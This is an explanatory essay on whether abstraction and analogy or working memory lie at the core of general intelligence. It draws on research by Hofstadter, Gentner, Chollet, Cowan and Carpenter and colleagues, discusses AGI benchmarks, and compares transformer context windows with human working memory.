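# Which cognitive capacities general intelligence requires, and how AI may differ from human minds

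## What the question is and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including ones for which the agent had no preparation. Humans are the best-studied example. Psychologists have found that people think by abstraction and analogy, and that they can hold only a handful of things in working memory while they do so. These findings describe how humans manage to be intelligent, but they don't settle whether something quite unlike a human could do it differently. The question is which capacities any general intelligence must have, and which belong only to the human kind. A participant in an online discussion asked whether anyone could conceive of a general intelligence without abstraction, and whether it was easier to conceive of one without working memory.

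People who want to measure AI systems have to take a position on this question, even if they don't intend to. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes working memory among ten abilities that an artificial general intelligence must have, and gives it a tenth of the total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, also lists ten faculties, but its "memory" faculty covers only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Burnell and colleagues think the division into short-term and long-term memory is a fact about the human brain that may not be relevant to AI, and that other features of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant too.

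### Abstraction and analogy

Abstraction means representing what many cases share and leaving out what differs, so that a lesson from one case applies to others. Someone who has used a lift in one building can use a lift anywhere, because they have learned that each button stands for a floor, whatever the colour of the panel or the number of storeys.

Analogy means matching the relations in one situation to those in another, and using the match to infer something about the second. For example, a driver stuck behind roadworks may think of a garden hose with a foot on it. The cars correspond to the water and the closed lane to the foot, so the driver infers that the narrow point is causing the delay, however long the queue behind it. Cars don't look like water and match it only in these relations. The inference may still be wrong because cars, unlike water, can brake.

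The two abilities are closely related. To see how the road is like a hose, the driver needs some idea of a narrowing that slows whatever passes through it, whether water or cars, and that idea is an abstraction. Comparing two cases is also a common way to form an abstraction.

Abstraction is especially productive with a compositional representation, a code that builds each new item from reusable parts, such as colours and shapes. Ten colours and ten shapes, for example, combine into a hundred coloured shapes, including ones that nobody has yet seen. But a red square beside a blue circle has the same four parts as a blue square beside a red circle, so a mind must also keep track of which parts belong together to tell the scenes apart. Psychologists call this binding.

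### Working memory and its limit

Working memory is the temporary store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. To add 47 and 38 without paper, a person adds 7 and 8, keeps the 5, carries the 1, and must still remember the 4 and the 3. Manipulation distinguishes working memory from psychologists' earlier concept of short-term memory, which, as *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts, held material for some 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearsed it. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch replaced that concept with a system that has one store for sounds, another for images, and a "central executive" that directs what happens in them.

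That directing depends on attention control, the ability to focus on what matters for the current goal and to resist or drop what does not, as when a diner follows one conversation in a loud restaurant. *Evolution of Working Memory*, by the philosopher Carruthers (2014), describes controlled attention as the main mechanism of working memory. On this account, attention boosts the activity of the neurons that carry a piece of information until it enters a global workspace, a limited set of contents that many brain systems can use at once for reasoning and report. The account also gives a practical test, which is to distract the person fully. Any information this wipes out was held in working memory, because long-term memories survive the interruption.

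Working-memory capacity is how much this system can hold and use at once, and in adults the usual figure is three to five separate items. Many readers will know the figure seven from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", which noted that adults can repeat back a list of about seven random digits or words. Miller counted chunks rather than individual letters or digits. A chunk is several pieces of information learned as one unit, which then counts as one item in working memory. *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) gives the example of FBICIAUSA, a string of nine letters that an American reader easily remembers as the three chunks FBI, CIA and USA.

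Chunks account for most of the gap between seven and four. Someone who hears seven digits can group them, much as telephone numbers are split into groups of two to four, and can silently rehearse the early digits while the sound of the last ones is still fresh in memory. The seven digits may then occupy only three or four places. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviews experiments that blocked these aids or allowed for them, and arrives at an average of about four chunks, with a range of three to five. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a later experiment in which participants, prevented from rehearsing silently, recalled about three chunks whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words. They therefore recalled about twice as many words when the words came in pairs, although the number of chunks stayed the same. Miller told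 Cowan in 2000 that he had suspected something like this all along.

Experimenters can also estimate the limit without words. They flash *N* coloured squares, blank the screen, show the squares again, and ask whether a particular one has changed colour. Suppose the viewer holds *k* of the squares and guesses about the rest, saying "changed" with probability *g*. Write *H* for the share of real changes that the viewer detects and *C* for the share of unchanged squares that the viewer correctly calls unchanged. Then

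*H* = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*)*g*, and 1 − *C* = (1 − *k*/*N*)*g*.

Subtracting one from the other removes the guessing and leaves *k* = *N*(*H* + *C* − 1). A viewer who sees eight squares, catches 70 percent of the changes and judges 75 percent of the unchanged squares correctly has a *k* of 8 × 0.45, or 3.6. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports that studies of young adults using this formula often find averages between three and four, though a few have found more than five.

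The number is disputed. Juan Pascual-Leone, a developmental psychologist, puts it nearer seven because, he argues, Cowan counts the facts a person holds but omits the procedures that must stay active alongside them. Cowan replies that the tasks behind the higher figure leave time for rehearsal and grouping. Morra and colleagues gave the same people a task from each camp. With brief displays in the colour task, the estimates differed by one unit, which they attribute to the procedure for doing that task. The span also depends on the material. Earlier experiments cited in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* put it at around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, four or five for colours, and only one or two for shaded cubes. "Three to five" is therefore a fair figure only for simple, separate items under conditions that prevent grouping.

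It is also uncertain what runs out when working memory reaches its limit. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on a randomly chosen one. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. They still remembered the words but had lost the link between each word and its place. Such mix-ups are examples of interference, which means errors that arise because stored items resemble one another or compete at recall.

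### What intelligence tests measure

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman summarised these correlations with a single statistical factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. The *g* factor describes differences within a population, not a mechanism in one mind. One could calculate a similar factor from decathlon results without supposing that a single mechanism makes athletes good at every event.

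Modern test designers mostly work with a hierarchy, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) sets it out, *g* stands at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and speed come below it, and dozens of narrow skills make up the base. The broad ability that matters most to the dispute is fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, with little help from learned knowledge. Testers often measure it with matrix puzzles, of which this is a very easy one:

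| ○ | ○○ | ○○○ |
|---|---|---|
| □ | □□ | □□□ |
| △ | △△ | ? |

The answer is three triangles. Finding it takes abstraction, to notice that each row keeps its shape and adds one at every step, and analogy, to apply that relation from the circles and squares to the triangles. Harder puzzles combine several rules. For example, the shading might alternate while a dot moves from corner to corner, so the solver also has to remember one rule while looking for the next. A person can fail such a puzzle because they do not find a rule or because they cannot keep it in mind, and the score alone does not show which.

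Definitions also blur the line between working memory and reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues define "on-the-spot reasoning" as the deliberate but flexible control of attention to solve novel problems, so attention control is part of reasoning by definition. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) classes both on-the-spot reasoning and working memory as fluid, although the scheme it draws on lists short-term memory as a separate ability. Anyone who cites the correlation between working memory and reasoning should therefore check how much the two measures overlap by construction.

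Testers may also report a system's cognitive profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across separate abilities, instead of combining the results into one score. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in 2025, it received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. That difference is not visible in its total score of 57 percent.

### Three meanings of "central"

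Much of the disagreement about which capacities are central to intelligence arises because "central" can mean three things. A capacity may be necessary in principle, so that no general intelligence could lack it. It may be necessary in practice, for any agent with limited time, data and memory. Or it may explain differences between people, so that those who have more of it score higher on intelligence tests.

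What an ability requires can differ from what predicts who is better at it. Every runner needs a heart, but in a club whose members all have equally good hearts, the finishing order might depend mainly on their lungs. A researcher who studied that club would find that lungs predict speed and hearts don't, because a quantity that does not vary cannot correlate with anything. This would not show that runners can do without hearts. It would also be a mistake to assume that whatever predicts speed is necessary for running. Better shoes might decide a race among well-matched runners, but people ran long before there were shoes.

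Necessity in principle and necessity in practice differ too. Imagine an agent with a table that lists the right response to every situation it could ever meet. It would need no abstraction, only a very large table. No physical agent could store such a table or live long enough to fill it in, so abstraction might be dispensable in principle and still indispensable to anything that could exist. (Whether the owner of the table would deserve to be called intelligent is another question.)

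Working memory shows why the distinction matters. Differences in working memory between people predict differences in fluid intelligence, but Carruthers notes that monkeys seem to have a span in the human range. In one experiment, a macaque recalled the first three positions in a sequence and was at chance on the fourth. Carruthers warns that nobody has yet run simple, parallel tests of retention on adults, children and other species. If monkeys do have a similar span, the size of working memory may help to rank people but do little to explain why people reason better than monkeys.

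### How a transformer language model works

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are language models of a type called the transformer. A transformer takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

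The calculation draws on the model's weights and its context window. The weights are the network's internal numbers, often many billions, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. They ordinarily stay fixed after training and hold whatever the model has retained of subjects such as grammar or chemistry. The context window is the text or other input that the model can consult when it produces its next output. A name that the user types enters the window without changing the weights. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within this context. A new conversation with such a system therefore begins without the contents of the last one, unless another program has saved them and adds them to the new window.

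The model draws on the window through a calculation called attention, which is distinct from a person's attention control. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. In "Anna lent Tom her bicycle, and he rode home", the calculation at "he" might give a large share to the value for "Tom". The network has a fixed number of layers that run one after another, and each layer runs many of these calculations in parallel.

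Because that number is fixed, the model can do only so much work per token. With written intermediate reasoning, the model gets around this limit by writing out steps before it answers (for 47 plus 38, the 15, then the carried 1, then the 8). Each step joins the window, where later calculations can use it, much as a person uses a sheet of paper.

*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, treats the context window as the counterpart of working memory and the window's size as its capacity. The two are more alike in role than in mechanism. A distraction does not erase text from the window, and the largest windows hold whole books, while an adult's working memory holds three to five items. The window's size also does not measure how much of that text a model can use in a single step.

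### The four positions

Some hold that abstraction and analogy are the core of general intelligence, and that humans' limited working memory is an accident of our design. Others hold that the core is working memory and the attention control that governs it, since nobody can compare or recombine things without first holding them in mind. Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue in *No Coincidence, George* that abstraction and working memory cannot be separated, because the representations that best carry over to new settings also restrict how many things a mind can process at once. The remaining view is that general intelligence is a collection of separate abilities with no core. The ten equally weighted scores of Hendrycks and colleagues fit this view best.

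## The case for abstraction and analogy as the core of intelligence

No two situations are exactly alike, so when an agent applies what it learned from an old case to a new one, it relies on the two being alike in some way that matters. People who put abstraction and analogy at the core of intelligence start from this observation, but they disagree about what counts as an analogy and how much else belongs in the core.

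### Analogy in ordinary thought

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter makes the broadest claim for analogy in *Presidential Lectures*, which reprints his 2001 essay on analogy as the core of cognition. He objects to treating analogy as one variety of reasoning among others and considers it "everything, or very nearly so".

Hofstadter's argument begins with recognition. Someone reads a newspaper report about one group violently driving another out of a region and thinks of the phrase "ethnic cleansing", although the report does not contain it. The reader would have thought of it just as easily after hearing the report or reading it in Braille, so the recognition does not depend on eyesight. The reader has matched new events to a category built from older ones. A new case is never exactly like the old ones, so the match is always inexact. He uses "analogy" to mean this kind of inexact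 matching.

A concept, on this account, is a package of such matches. People extend "shadow", for example, to the rain shadow behind a mountain range and to a swimmer in the shadow of a mother who competed in the Olympics, and they readily understand someone who calls the bare patch under a tree after a snowfall a "snow shadow". *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) makes the same point with "bridge", which people extend from rivers to noses, songs, loans and the gender gap. Mitchell, a computer scientist who has worked with Hofstadter, describes abstraction as the extension of a concept to new situations, and analogy as the process that drives it. Holders of this view therefore treat the two as a single core of intelligence.

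Hofstadter also thinks that analogy moves a person from one thought to the next. He was once trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word, and had pinned his hopes on the silent "k" of "kn". As those hopes faded, he remembered standing at the end of a pier in a Danish village some fifteen years earlier, hoping that a friend would spot him there. The two episodes shared only a fading hope in a romantic long shot. He describes thinking as a loop in which a person retrieves a long-term memory, unpacks some of its parts in short-term memory, and perceives something in them that calls up another memory.

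The loop passes through short-term memory, and Hofstadter rejects models in which all thinking happens within long-term memory. But the loop does not require short-term memory to be small, so it is compatible with the claim that the limited capacity of human working memory is an accident.

Keith Holyoak, a psychologist who has studied analogy for about fifty years, adds evidence from intelligence tests. In *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an MIT Press Reader interview about his book *The Human Edge*, he cites work by the educational psychologist Richard Snow, whose team compared people's results on a wide range of ability tests. Some of the strongest correlations involved analogy tests, whether verbal, mathematical or spatial. Holyoak concludes that analogy tests are excellent measures of fluid intelligence. However, this evidence is about differences between people, and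 advocates of working memory can also cite correlations.

### Structure-mapping, step by step

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines analogy more narrowly and precisely. Her theory explains why only some similarities matter to an analogy. For example, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great" counts.

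Her main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. To use it, a person must first represent what they know about the solar system. Gentner divides this knowledge into objects (the sun, a planet), attributes of a single object (the sun is yellow), relations between objects (the planet revolves around the sun), and higher-order relations, which connect whole statements (the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it).

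The person then aligns the two domains, matching the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. Gentner and Forbus (2025) restate the two constraints on this step. Each element may have only one counterpart, and if two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond too. So if "the sun attracts the planet" matches "the nucleus attracts the electron", the sun must match the nucleus and cannot also match the electron.

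Some of the knowledge now carries across and some does not:

| Solar system | Atom | Why it does or does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | – | Attribute of a single object |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | – | Relation, but isolated from the others |
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron | Part of a connected system |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Part of a connected system |
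| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus | Part of a connected system |

"Hotter than" and "more massive than" have the same form, so the theory needs a reason to keep one and drop the other. Gentner's reason is the systematicity principle, which holds that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and motion constrain one another. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around the planet. In the solar system the connections are

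*F* = *Gm*ₛ*m*ₚ/*R*² = *m*ₚ*a*ₚ = *m*ₛ*a*ₛ,

where *F* is the size of the force, *m* mass, *a* acceleration, *R* the distance between the bodies and *G* a constant, with s for the sun and p for the planet. The atom has a matching set,

*F* = *kq*ₙ*q*ₑ/*R*² = *m*ₑ*a*ₑ = *m*ₙ*a*ₙ,

where *q* is the size of the electric charge and *k* another constant, with n for the nucleus and e for the electron. In both cases the same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more. Temperature appears in neither set. Gentner does not suppose that people work through the equations, only that they have some sense of which facts hang together.

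The last step is to project an inference. Suppose a student knows that the nucleus attracts the electron and is heavier, but doesn't know how the electron moves. In the solar system, the planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it and is heavier. The student replaces the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron in this causal statement, and infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

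Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that analogy is inductive, so its conclusions must fit what is already known about the new domain. Rutherford's planetary model of the atom eventually failed this test. Under classical physics, an orbiting electron would radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus. Quantum mechanics replaced the planetary orbits.

Structure-mapping also makes the link between analogy and abstraction precise. If the student removes the sun and the planet but keeps the relations between them, the result is the idea of a central force system, in which one body attracts another that revolves around it. Applying that idea to the atom uses the same mapping as the analogy, except that there are no details about the sun, such as its yellow color, to discard. Gentner therefore treats analogy and abstraction as parts of a continuum. Comparing two cases makes their common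 structure easier to notice. A person may then store that structure, especially if it has a name, and apply it to a third case.

Programmers have turned the theory into software called the Structure-Mapping Engine. Mitchell describes how Lovett and colleagues used it in a system that attempted a standard set of 60 matrix puzzles. The system compared neighbouring panels to describe the change along each row, compared the rows to find a more general pattern, and picked the answer that best completed the third row. It solved 56 of the 60. But people had already divided the pictures into objects, and the programmers had supplied the list of attributes and changes it could use. This gave the system a lot of help in working out which features of the picture matter, which is much of the difficulty for a human solver.

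### Choosing how to describe the situation

Hofstadter devised a family of letter puzzles to show how much an analogy depends on how the situation is described. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to? Most people would say *pqrt*, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with its successor". With *ppqqrrss* the natural answer is *ppqqrrtt*, which treats each pair as if it were one letter. Hofstadter calls replacing one concept with a related one "conceptual slippage".

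Now try *xyz*. The letter *z* has no successor, so the solver has to describe the original change differently:

- If the rule is "replace the last letter with *d*", the answer is *xyd*.
- If it is "replace every *c* with *d*", *xyz* stays as it is.
- If the alphabet runs in a circle, *a* follows *z* and the answer is *xya*.
- If the two strings are mirror images, the answer is *wyz*.

The mirror-image answer, *wyz*, takes the most explaining. The string *abc* begins with the first letter of the alphabet and *xyz* ends with the last, so *a* corresponds to *z*. The left end of one string then corresponds to the right end of the other, and moving forward through the alphabet corresponds to moving backward. "Replace the rightmost letter with its successor" therefore becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", which turns *xyz* into *wyz*. None of the four answers is simply wrong,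 but *wyz* preserves the most structure because a single reversal accounts for every correspondence.

A solver can reach *wyz* only by noticing that *a* is the first letter of the alphabet, a fact that is useless for most of these puzzles. If a programmer writes that fact into the description beforehand, the programmer has already solved much of the puzzle. Mitchell and Hofstadter therefore built a program called Copycat that describes the strings and maps them at the same time. It has a network of concepts such as "successor" and "group", and a workspace that serves as its working memory, where many small processes add and remove descriptions. When a process finds an instance of a concept, that concept becomes more active, activation spreads to related concepts, and the active concepts trigger searches for further instances. In the *xyz* puzzle, "last letter" could activate "first letter",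 and a search for a first letter would find the *a* in *abc*. A number called the temperature controls how random the searches are. It starts high, so the program tries many descriptions, and falls as a coherent one emerges.

Mitchell objects to the Structure-Mapping Engine because real situations do not come already divided into objects, attributes and relations. One could describe the Golden Gate Bridge as an object, or as a relation between a bridge and the two places it joins. When Joe Biden called himself a bridge to a new generation of leaders, he described a relation between himself and that generation. A program that only matches statements of the same form may miss a comparison that listeners understand. The Engine's developers have replied, and some versions can revise a description after a poor match, though Mitchell considers these revisions limited.

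Mitchell acknowledges that Copycat has weaknesses too. Its makers built its concepts by hand, gave it both situations rather than having it retrieve one from memory, and tuned it in a somewhat ad hoc way. Structure-mapping specifies what makes a match good, while Copycat shows how searching for a good match can change how the situations are described. Neither explains how a mind acquires its concepts. If analogy is the core of intelligence, that core has to include choosing how to describe the situations, which is harder to specify than matching them.

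### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, begins with how to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of it, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or with enough training data. A program may play superb chess and be unable to learn draughts. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If one leaves out the weights that he gives to different tasks and skill levels, each task contributes

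generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples leave unexplained. The two terms in the denominator, prior knowledge and experience, measure how much information about the solution the system had at the start and how much it received while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that needed half as much prior knowledge and experience in total scores twice as high. The imaginary agent with a ready-made table of responses would score low, because it had all of its skill from the start.

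A learner needs abstraction to score well, although the formula has no term for it. When the examples leave much of the solution unexplained, the learner needs an idea that applies beyond them. Chollet built a test on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest of them. The colours and positions vary, so memorising them doesn't help. Chollet designed the tasks to assume only basic knowledge that people acquire early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

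Chollet and Hofstadter both value flexibility, but they treat knowledge differently. For Hofstadter, a person becomes a better thinker by accumulating concepts over a lifetime. He thinks babies cannot remember events because their concepts are still too small to take in a whole event. Chollet's formula discounts accumulated knowledge, so an adult who solves a problem by recalling a similar one gets less credit than a child who solves it with less prior knowledge. Hofstadter also denies that everyday thought resembles problem-solving, while Chollet tests intelligence with problems. Finally, Hofstadter describes how thinking works, while Chollet's definition would apply even to a system that worked in some other way.

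This last difference makes Chollet's account more useful for comparing humans with machines, because it leaves open whether abstraction is the only route to efficient learning. But his formula cannot produce actual scores, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce a solution, and no general procedure can find that length. In practice, Chollet has to rely on tests like ARC and on his judgement of what test-takers already know.

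### Relational thought in humans and other animals

Supporters of this view also point to the gap between humans and other animals. Charles Darwin thought the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was one of degree, not kind. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argued that other animals perceive many relations, such as one thing being larger than another, but only humans reinterpret what they perceive in terms of abstract roles and higher-order relations. For instance, a person who understands "rival" can apply it to dogs, companies or armies, even though these look nothing alike.

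Relational thought could explain the gap even if monkeys and humans have similar working-memory spans, but only if other animals lack such thought. The best-known test is relational matching. An animal sees the pair AA and must choose between BB and CD. The correct choice is BB, which shares no letter with AA but has the same relation between its parts. Gentner (2003) reports in *Why We're So Smart* that chimpanzees could solve such problems after learning one symbol for "same" and another for "different". Macaques given the same training learned to match objects but not relations. Infant chimpanzees showed some sensitivity to the relation without any symbols. After handling several pairs of identical objects, they took more interest in a pair of different objects.

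Penn and colleagues doubted that success on this test requires relational thought. AA and BB both look uniform and CD looks varied, so an animal could match AA to BB by how varied each pair looks. That explanation does not fit an experiment by Haun and Call that Gentner describes in her 2025 article. Apes and children had to find a hidden reward by using the relative position of containers in two separate arrays. Gorillas, orangutans and three-year-olds succeeded only when a physical link, such as a tube, joined the matching places. Chimpanzees, bonobos and four-year-olds succeeded when the links were only visual. Gentner concludes that analogical ability does not appear to be unique to humans, though humans have far more of it.

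Holyoak told The MIT Press Reader that animals achieve such results through "Early Systems", each adapted to a limited domain such as cause and effect. He said humans have these too, along with a "Late System" that handles relations in any domain and appears at about the age of three. In one of his experiments, children heard about a genie who rolled his magic carpet into a tube and moved his jewels through it. They then had to move balls between two bowls that were too far apart to reach. One four-year-old thought, without a hint, of rolling a sheet of paper into a tube, and children of ten to twelve almost always solved the problem, at least after a hint. The interview includes no comparable result from animals. But Holyoak's distinction is hard to refute, because one can attribute almost any success by an animal in a single domain to an Early System. A stronger test would be whether an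 animal can apply a relation from one domain to an unrelated one without training in the second.

In the main reply to *Darwin's Mistake* from proponents of analogy, *Relational language supports relational cognition in humans and apes*, Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that human superiority comes from an exceptional relational ability, but argue that a developed symbol system such as language is also necessary. Gentner's earlier article explains how language and relational ability could reinforce each other. Comparison reveals a relation, a word such as "barrier" preserves it, and the named relation is then easier to spot in the next comparison. Her evidence includes chimpanzees who could get the larger of two amounts of candy only by pointing to the smaller. With real candy, they kept pointing to the larger pile. When numerals stood for the amounts, they learned to point to the smaller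 one.

The evidence from children is less clear. They do better on mapping tasks when an experimenter uses words such as "top", "middle" and "bottom", but Gentner concedes that all normal children can eventually do these tasks without hearing the words. Some abstraction also comes before speech. In one experiment, infants of about seven months heard sixteen strings of syllables, three times each, that all followed one pattern, such as *pa-ti-pa*. When they then heard new syllables, they paid more attention to those in a different pattern than to those in the old one. Language therefore cannot be the source of all abstraction, although it may greatly extend it.

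Humans differ from other apes in more than analogy, which weakens the claim that analogy alone is the core of intelligence. In *Mutual bootstrapping between language and analogical processing*, Gentner describes structure-mapping as arguably the key inherent difference between humans and other great apes, but considers language equally important. Holyoak names three capacities that set humans apart (thinking about relations, language and understanding other minds) and says that each depends on distinct neural pathways. Because the species differ in all of these capacities at once, comparing them cannot show which one general intelligence requires.

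### Whether "analogy" covers too much

Hofstadter uses "analogy" so broadly that it is hard to think of a mental activity it excludes. His research group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, draws no distinction between the memory of one event and a concept formed from many. Remembering, recognising and comparing then all count as analogy, but so would much simpler behaviour. A frog flicks its tongue at small moving objects, though no two flies are exactly alike. If inexact matching to a category is enough for analogy, the frog makes analogies, and analogy cannot explain why people are more intelligent than frogs. Human categories do stretch much further than a frog's, as a defender could point out, but then the stretching explains the difference and needs its own theory. Hofstadter allows that his view may be overambitious and somewhat wrong.

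Gentner's narrower sense is easier to test, because it separates shared relations from surface resemblance. If people usually thought by deep relational analogy, they should often recall useful cases that look quite different from the problem in front of them. Holyoak and Mary Gick examined this with a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. People found this solution much more often if they had read about a general who split his army into small groups that converged on a fortress. But Holyoak acknowledges that people often fail to retrieve a helpful analogy on their own.

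Hofstadter and his co-author Emmanuel Sander objected that memory experiments of this kind are artificial because the experimenter supplies the material to remember. Trench and Minervino (2015), whose study Gentner describes, addressed the objection by using popular films that participants had already seen. Participants read about a situation analogous to one in a film such as *Jurassic Park* and had to produce a persuasive analogy. The film was used by 70 percent of participants when the situation resembled it on the surface, but by 30 percent when only the relations matched.

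This is evidence against the idea that relational analogy drives most of the movement from one thought to the next. It is weaker evidence against the idea that analogy makes general intelligence possible, because relational analogies can be rare and still important, and experts retrieve purely relational matches more readily than novices. Much stronger evidence against that second idea would be a person who lost the ability to match relations across domains but still learned unfamiliar tasks as quickly as before, or a machine that learned new skills efficiently by Chollet's standard without reusing anything across tasks.

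The opposite finding, that people who fail at relational matching also reason badly, would be harder to interpret. Suppose someone compares a picture of a dog chasing a cat with one of a cat chasing a mouse. The first cat corresponds by role to the mouse, since both are being chased. Gentner cites evidence that adults shown pictures like these often match the similar objects instead (here, the two cats), especially under heavy mental load. These adults understand chasing, so their mistake may come from too little spare working memory.

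## The case for working memory as the core of intelligence

A driver who notices that a blocked road is like a pinched garden hose has to keep both in mind long enough to compare them. Any reasoning with more than one step also requires keeping information in mind, because the result of the first step must still be available when the second begins. People who put working memory at the core of intelligence think its capacity sets the limit on what a mind can work out. In their view, a mind abstracts and draws analogies in working memory, and a mind with more working memory can do both with harder material.

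### Two programs that take an intelligence test

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, worked this idea out in detail. They studied how college students solve Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of fluid intelligence made up of matrix puzzles. They tracked the students' eye movements, asked them to think aloud, and wrote two computer programs that solve the puzzles in much the same way. The following puzzle uses the same three rules as their sample item:

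| diamond, black vertical line | square, striped vertical line | triangle, clear vertical line |
|---|---|---|
| square, clear horizontal line | triangle, black horizontal line | diamond, striped horizontal line |
| triangle, striped slanting line | diamond, clear slanting line | ? |

A solver might start by comparing the first two cells of the top row. Both contain a line, so the lines probably correspond, and so do the diamond in one cell and the square in the other. The third cell adds a triangle, and the solver infers the first rule, that each row has one diamond, one square and one triangle. The solver then looks along the row again and finds the second rule, that each row has one black, one striped and one clear line. The third rule is that the lines in a row all point the same way. The missing cell must therefore hold a square with a black slanting line.

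The test-taker picks from eight answers, and some of the wrong ones satisfy only some of the rules. Someone who works out the shapes but loses track of the lines may choose a square with the wrong line. When students made errors on puzzles with several rules, their spoken reports left out at least one rule or feature about half the time.

Carpenter and colleagues call each use of a rule in a puzzle a rule token, and they use the number of tokens to measure how much the solver has to keep track of. They get the best predictions by leaving out rules that only keep something constant along a row, which seem to add almost no difficulty. Counted this way, the puzzle above has two tokens. This count explained 57 percent of the variation in error rates among 32 puzzles, but error rates did not rise steadily with each added token. On puzzles that used only the "one of each" kind of rule, 12 students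 made errors 29 percent of the time with either one or two tokens and 66 percent of the time with three.

The first program, FAIRAVEN, consists of 121 if-then rules that read from and write to a working memory. It compares neighbouring cells, records what is the same and what differs, and checks whether the pattern fits a kind of rule it was programmed with. It solved 23 of 34 puzzles, the same as the students' median score. It often failed when it found evidence for several rules at once, because it pursued them all in parallel and mixed up its records. It also could not backtrack if it had first matched the wrong figures.

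The second program, BETTERAVEN, adds a goal monitor, a set of 15 if-then rules that divides the task into goals and subgoals. The goal "solve the puzzle" leads to "find all the rules in the top row", which leads to "compare neighbouring cells". The monitor records which goals the program has met, lets it work out only one rule at a time, and makes it backtrack when a guess fails. BETTERAVEN solved 32 of the 34 puzzles, about as many as the best student.

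Goal management was not its only advantage. BETTERAVEN also knew a more abstract kind of rule, in which a feature appears in two cells of a row and is missing from the third. To find such a rule, a solver has to accept that a figure in one cell may correspond to nothing in another. Carpenter and colleagues therefore damaged the program in different ways to see how much each advantage contributed:

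| Version of the program | Puzzles solved (of 34) |
|---|---|
| FAIRAVEN | 23 |
| BETTERAVEN | 32 |
| BETTERAVEN without the more abstract rule | 23 |
| BETTERAVEN, losing goals after three rules | 21 |
| BETTERAVEN, losing goals after four rules | 24 |
| BETTERAVEN, losing goals after five rules | 28 |

Both kinds of damage did serious harm, and it is hard to say which mattered more, because the puzzles with the abstract rule also tended to have many rules. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people differ both in abstraction and in how well they manage goals in working memory. Their programs are as much evidence for the role of abstraction as for that of working memory, though they are often cited in support of working memory.

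In a second experiment, Carpenter and colleagues tried to isolate goal management with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest of four disks, the player must first clear away the three above it, which requires first clearing away the top two, and so on. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2*ᴺ* − 1 moves, or 127 for seven disks. The researchers taught 45 students this strategy beforehand, so the students had little to discover and mainly had to remember where they were in the plan. Errors on the Tower of Hanoi correlated with errors on Raven's test at 0.77, and the correlation was still 0.57 without the nine lowest scorers. Students made more errors on moves that required setting up new subgoals. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even this task involves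 some abstraction, because the player must recognise the same pattern in many arrangements of disks.

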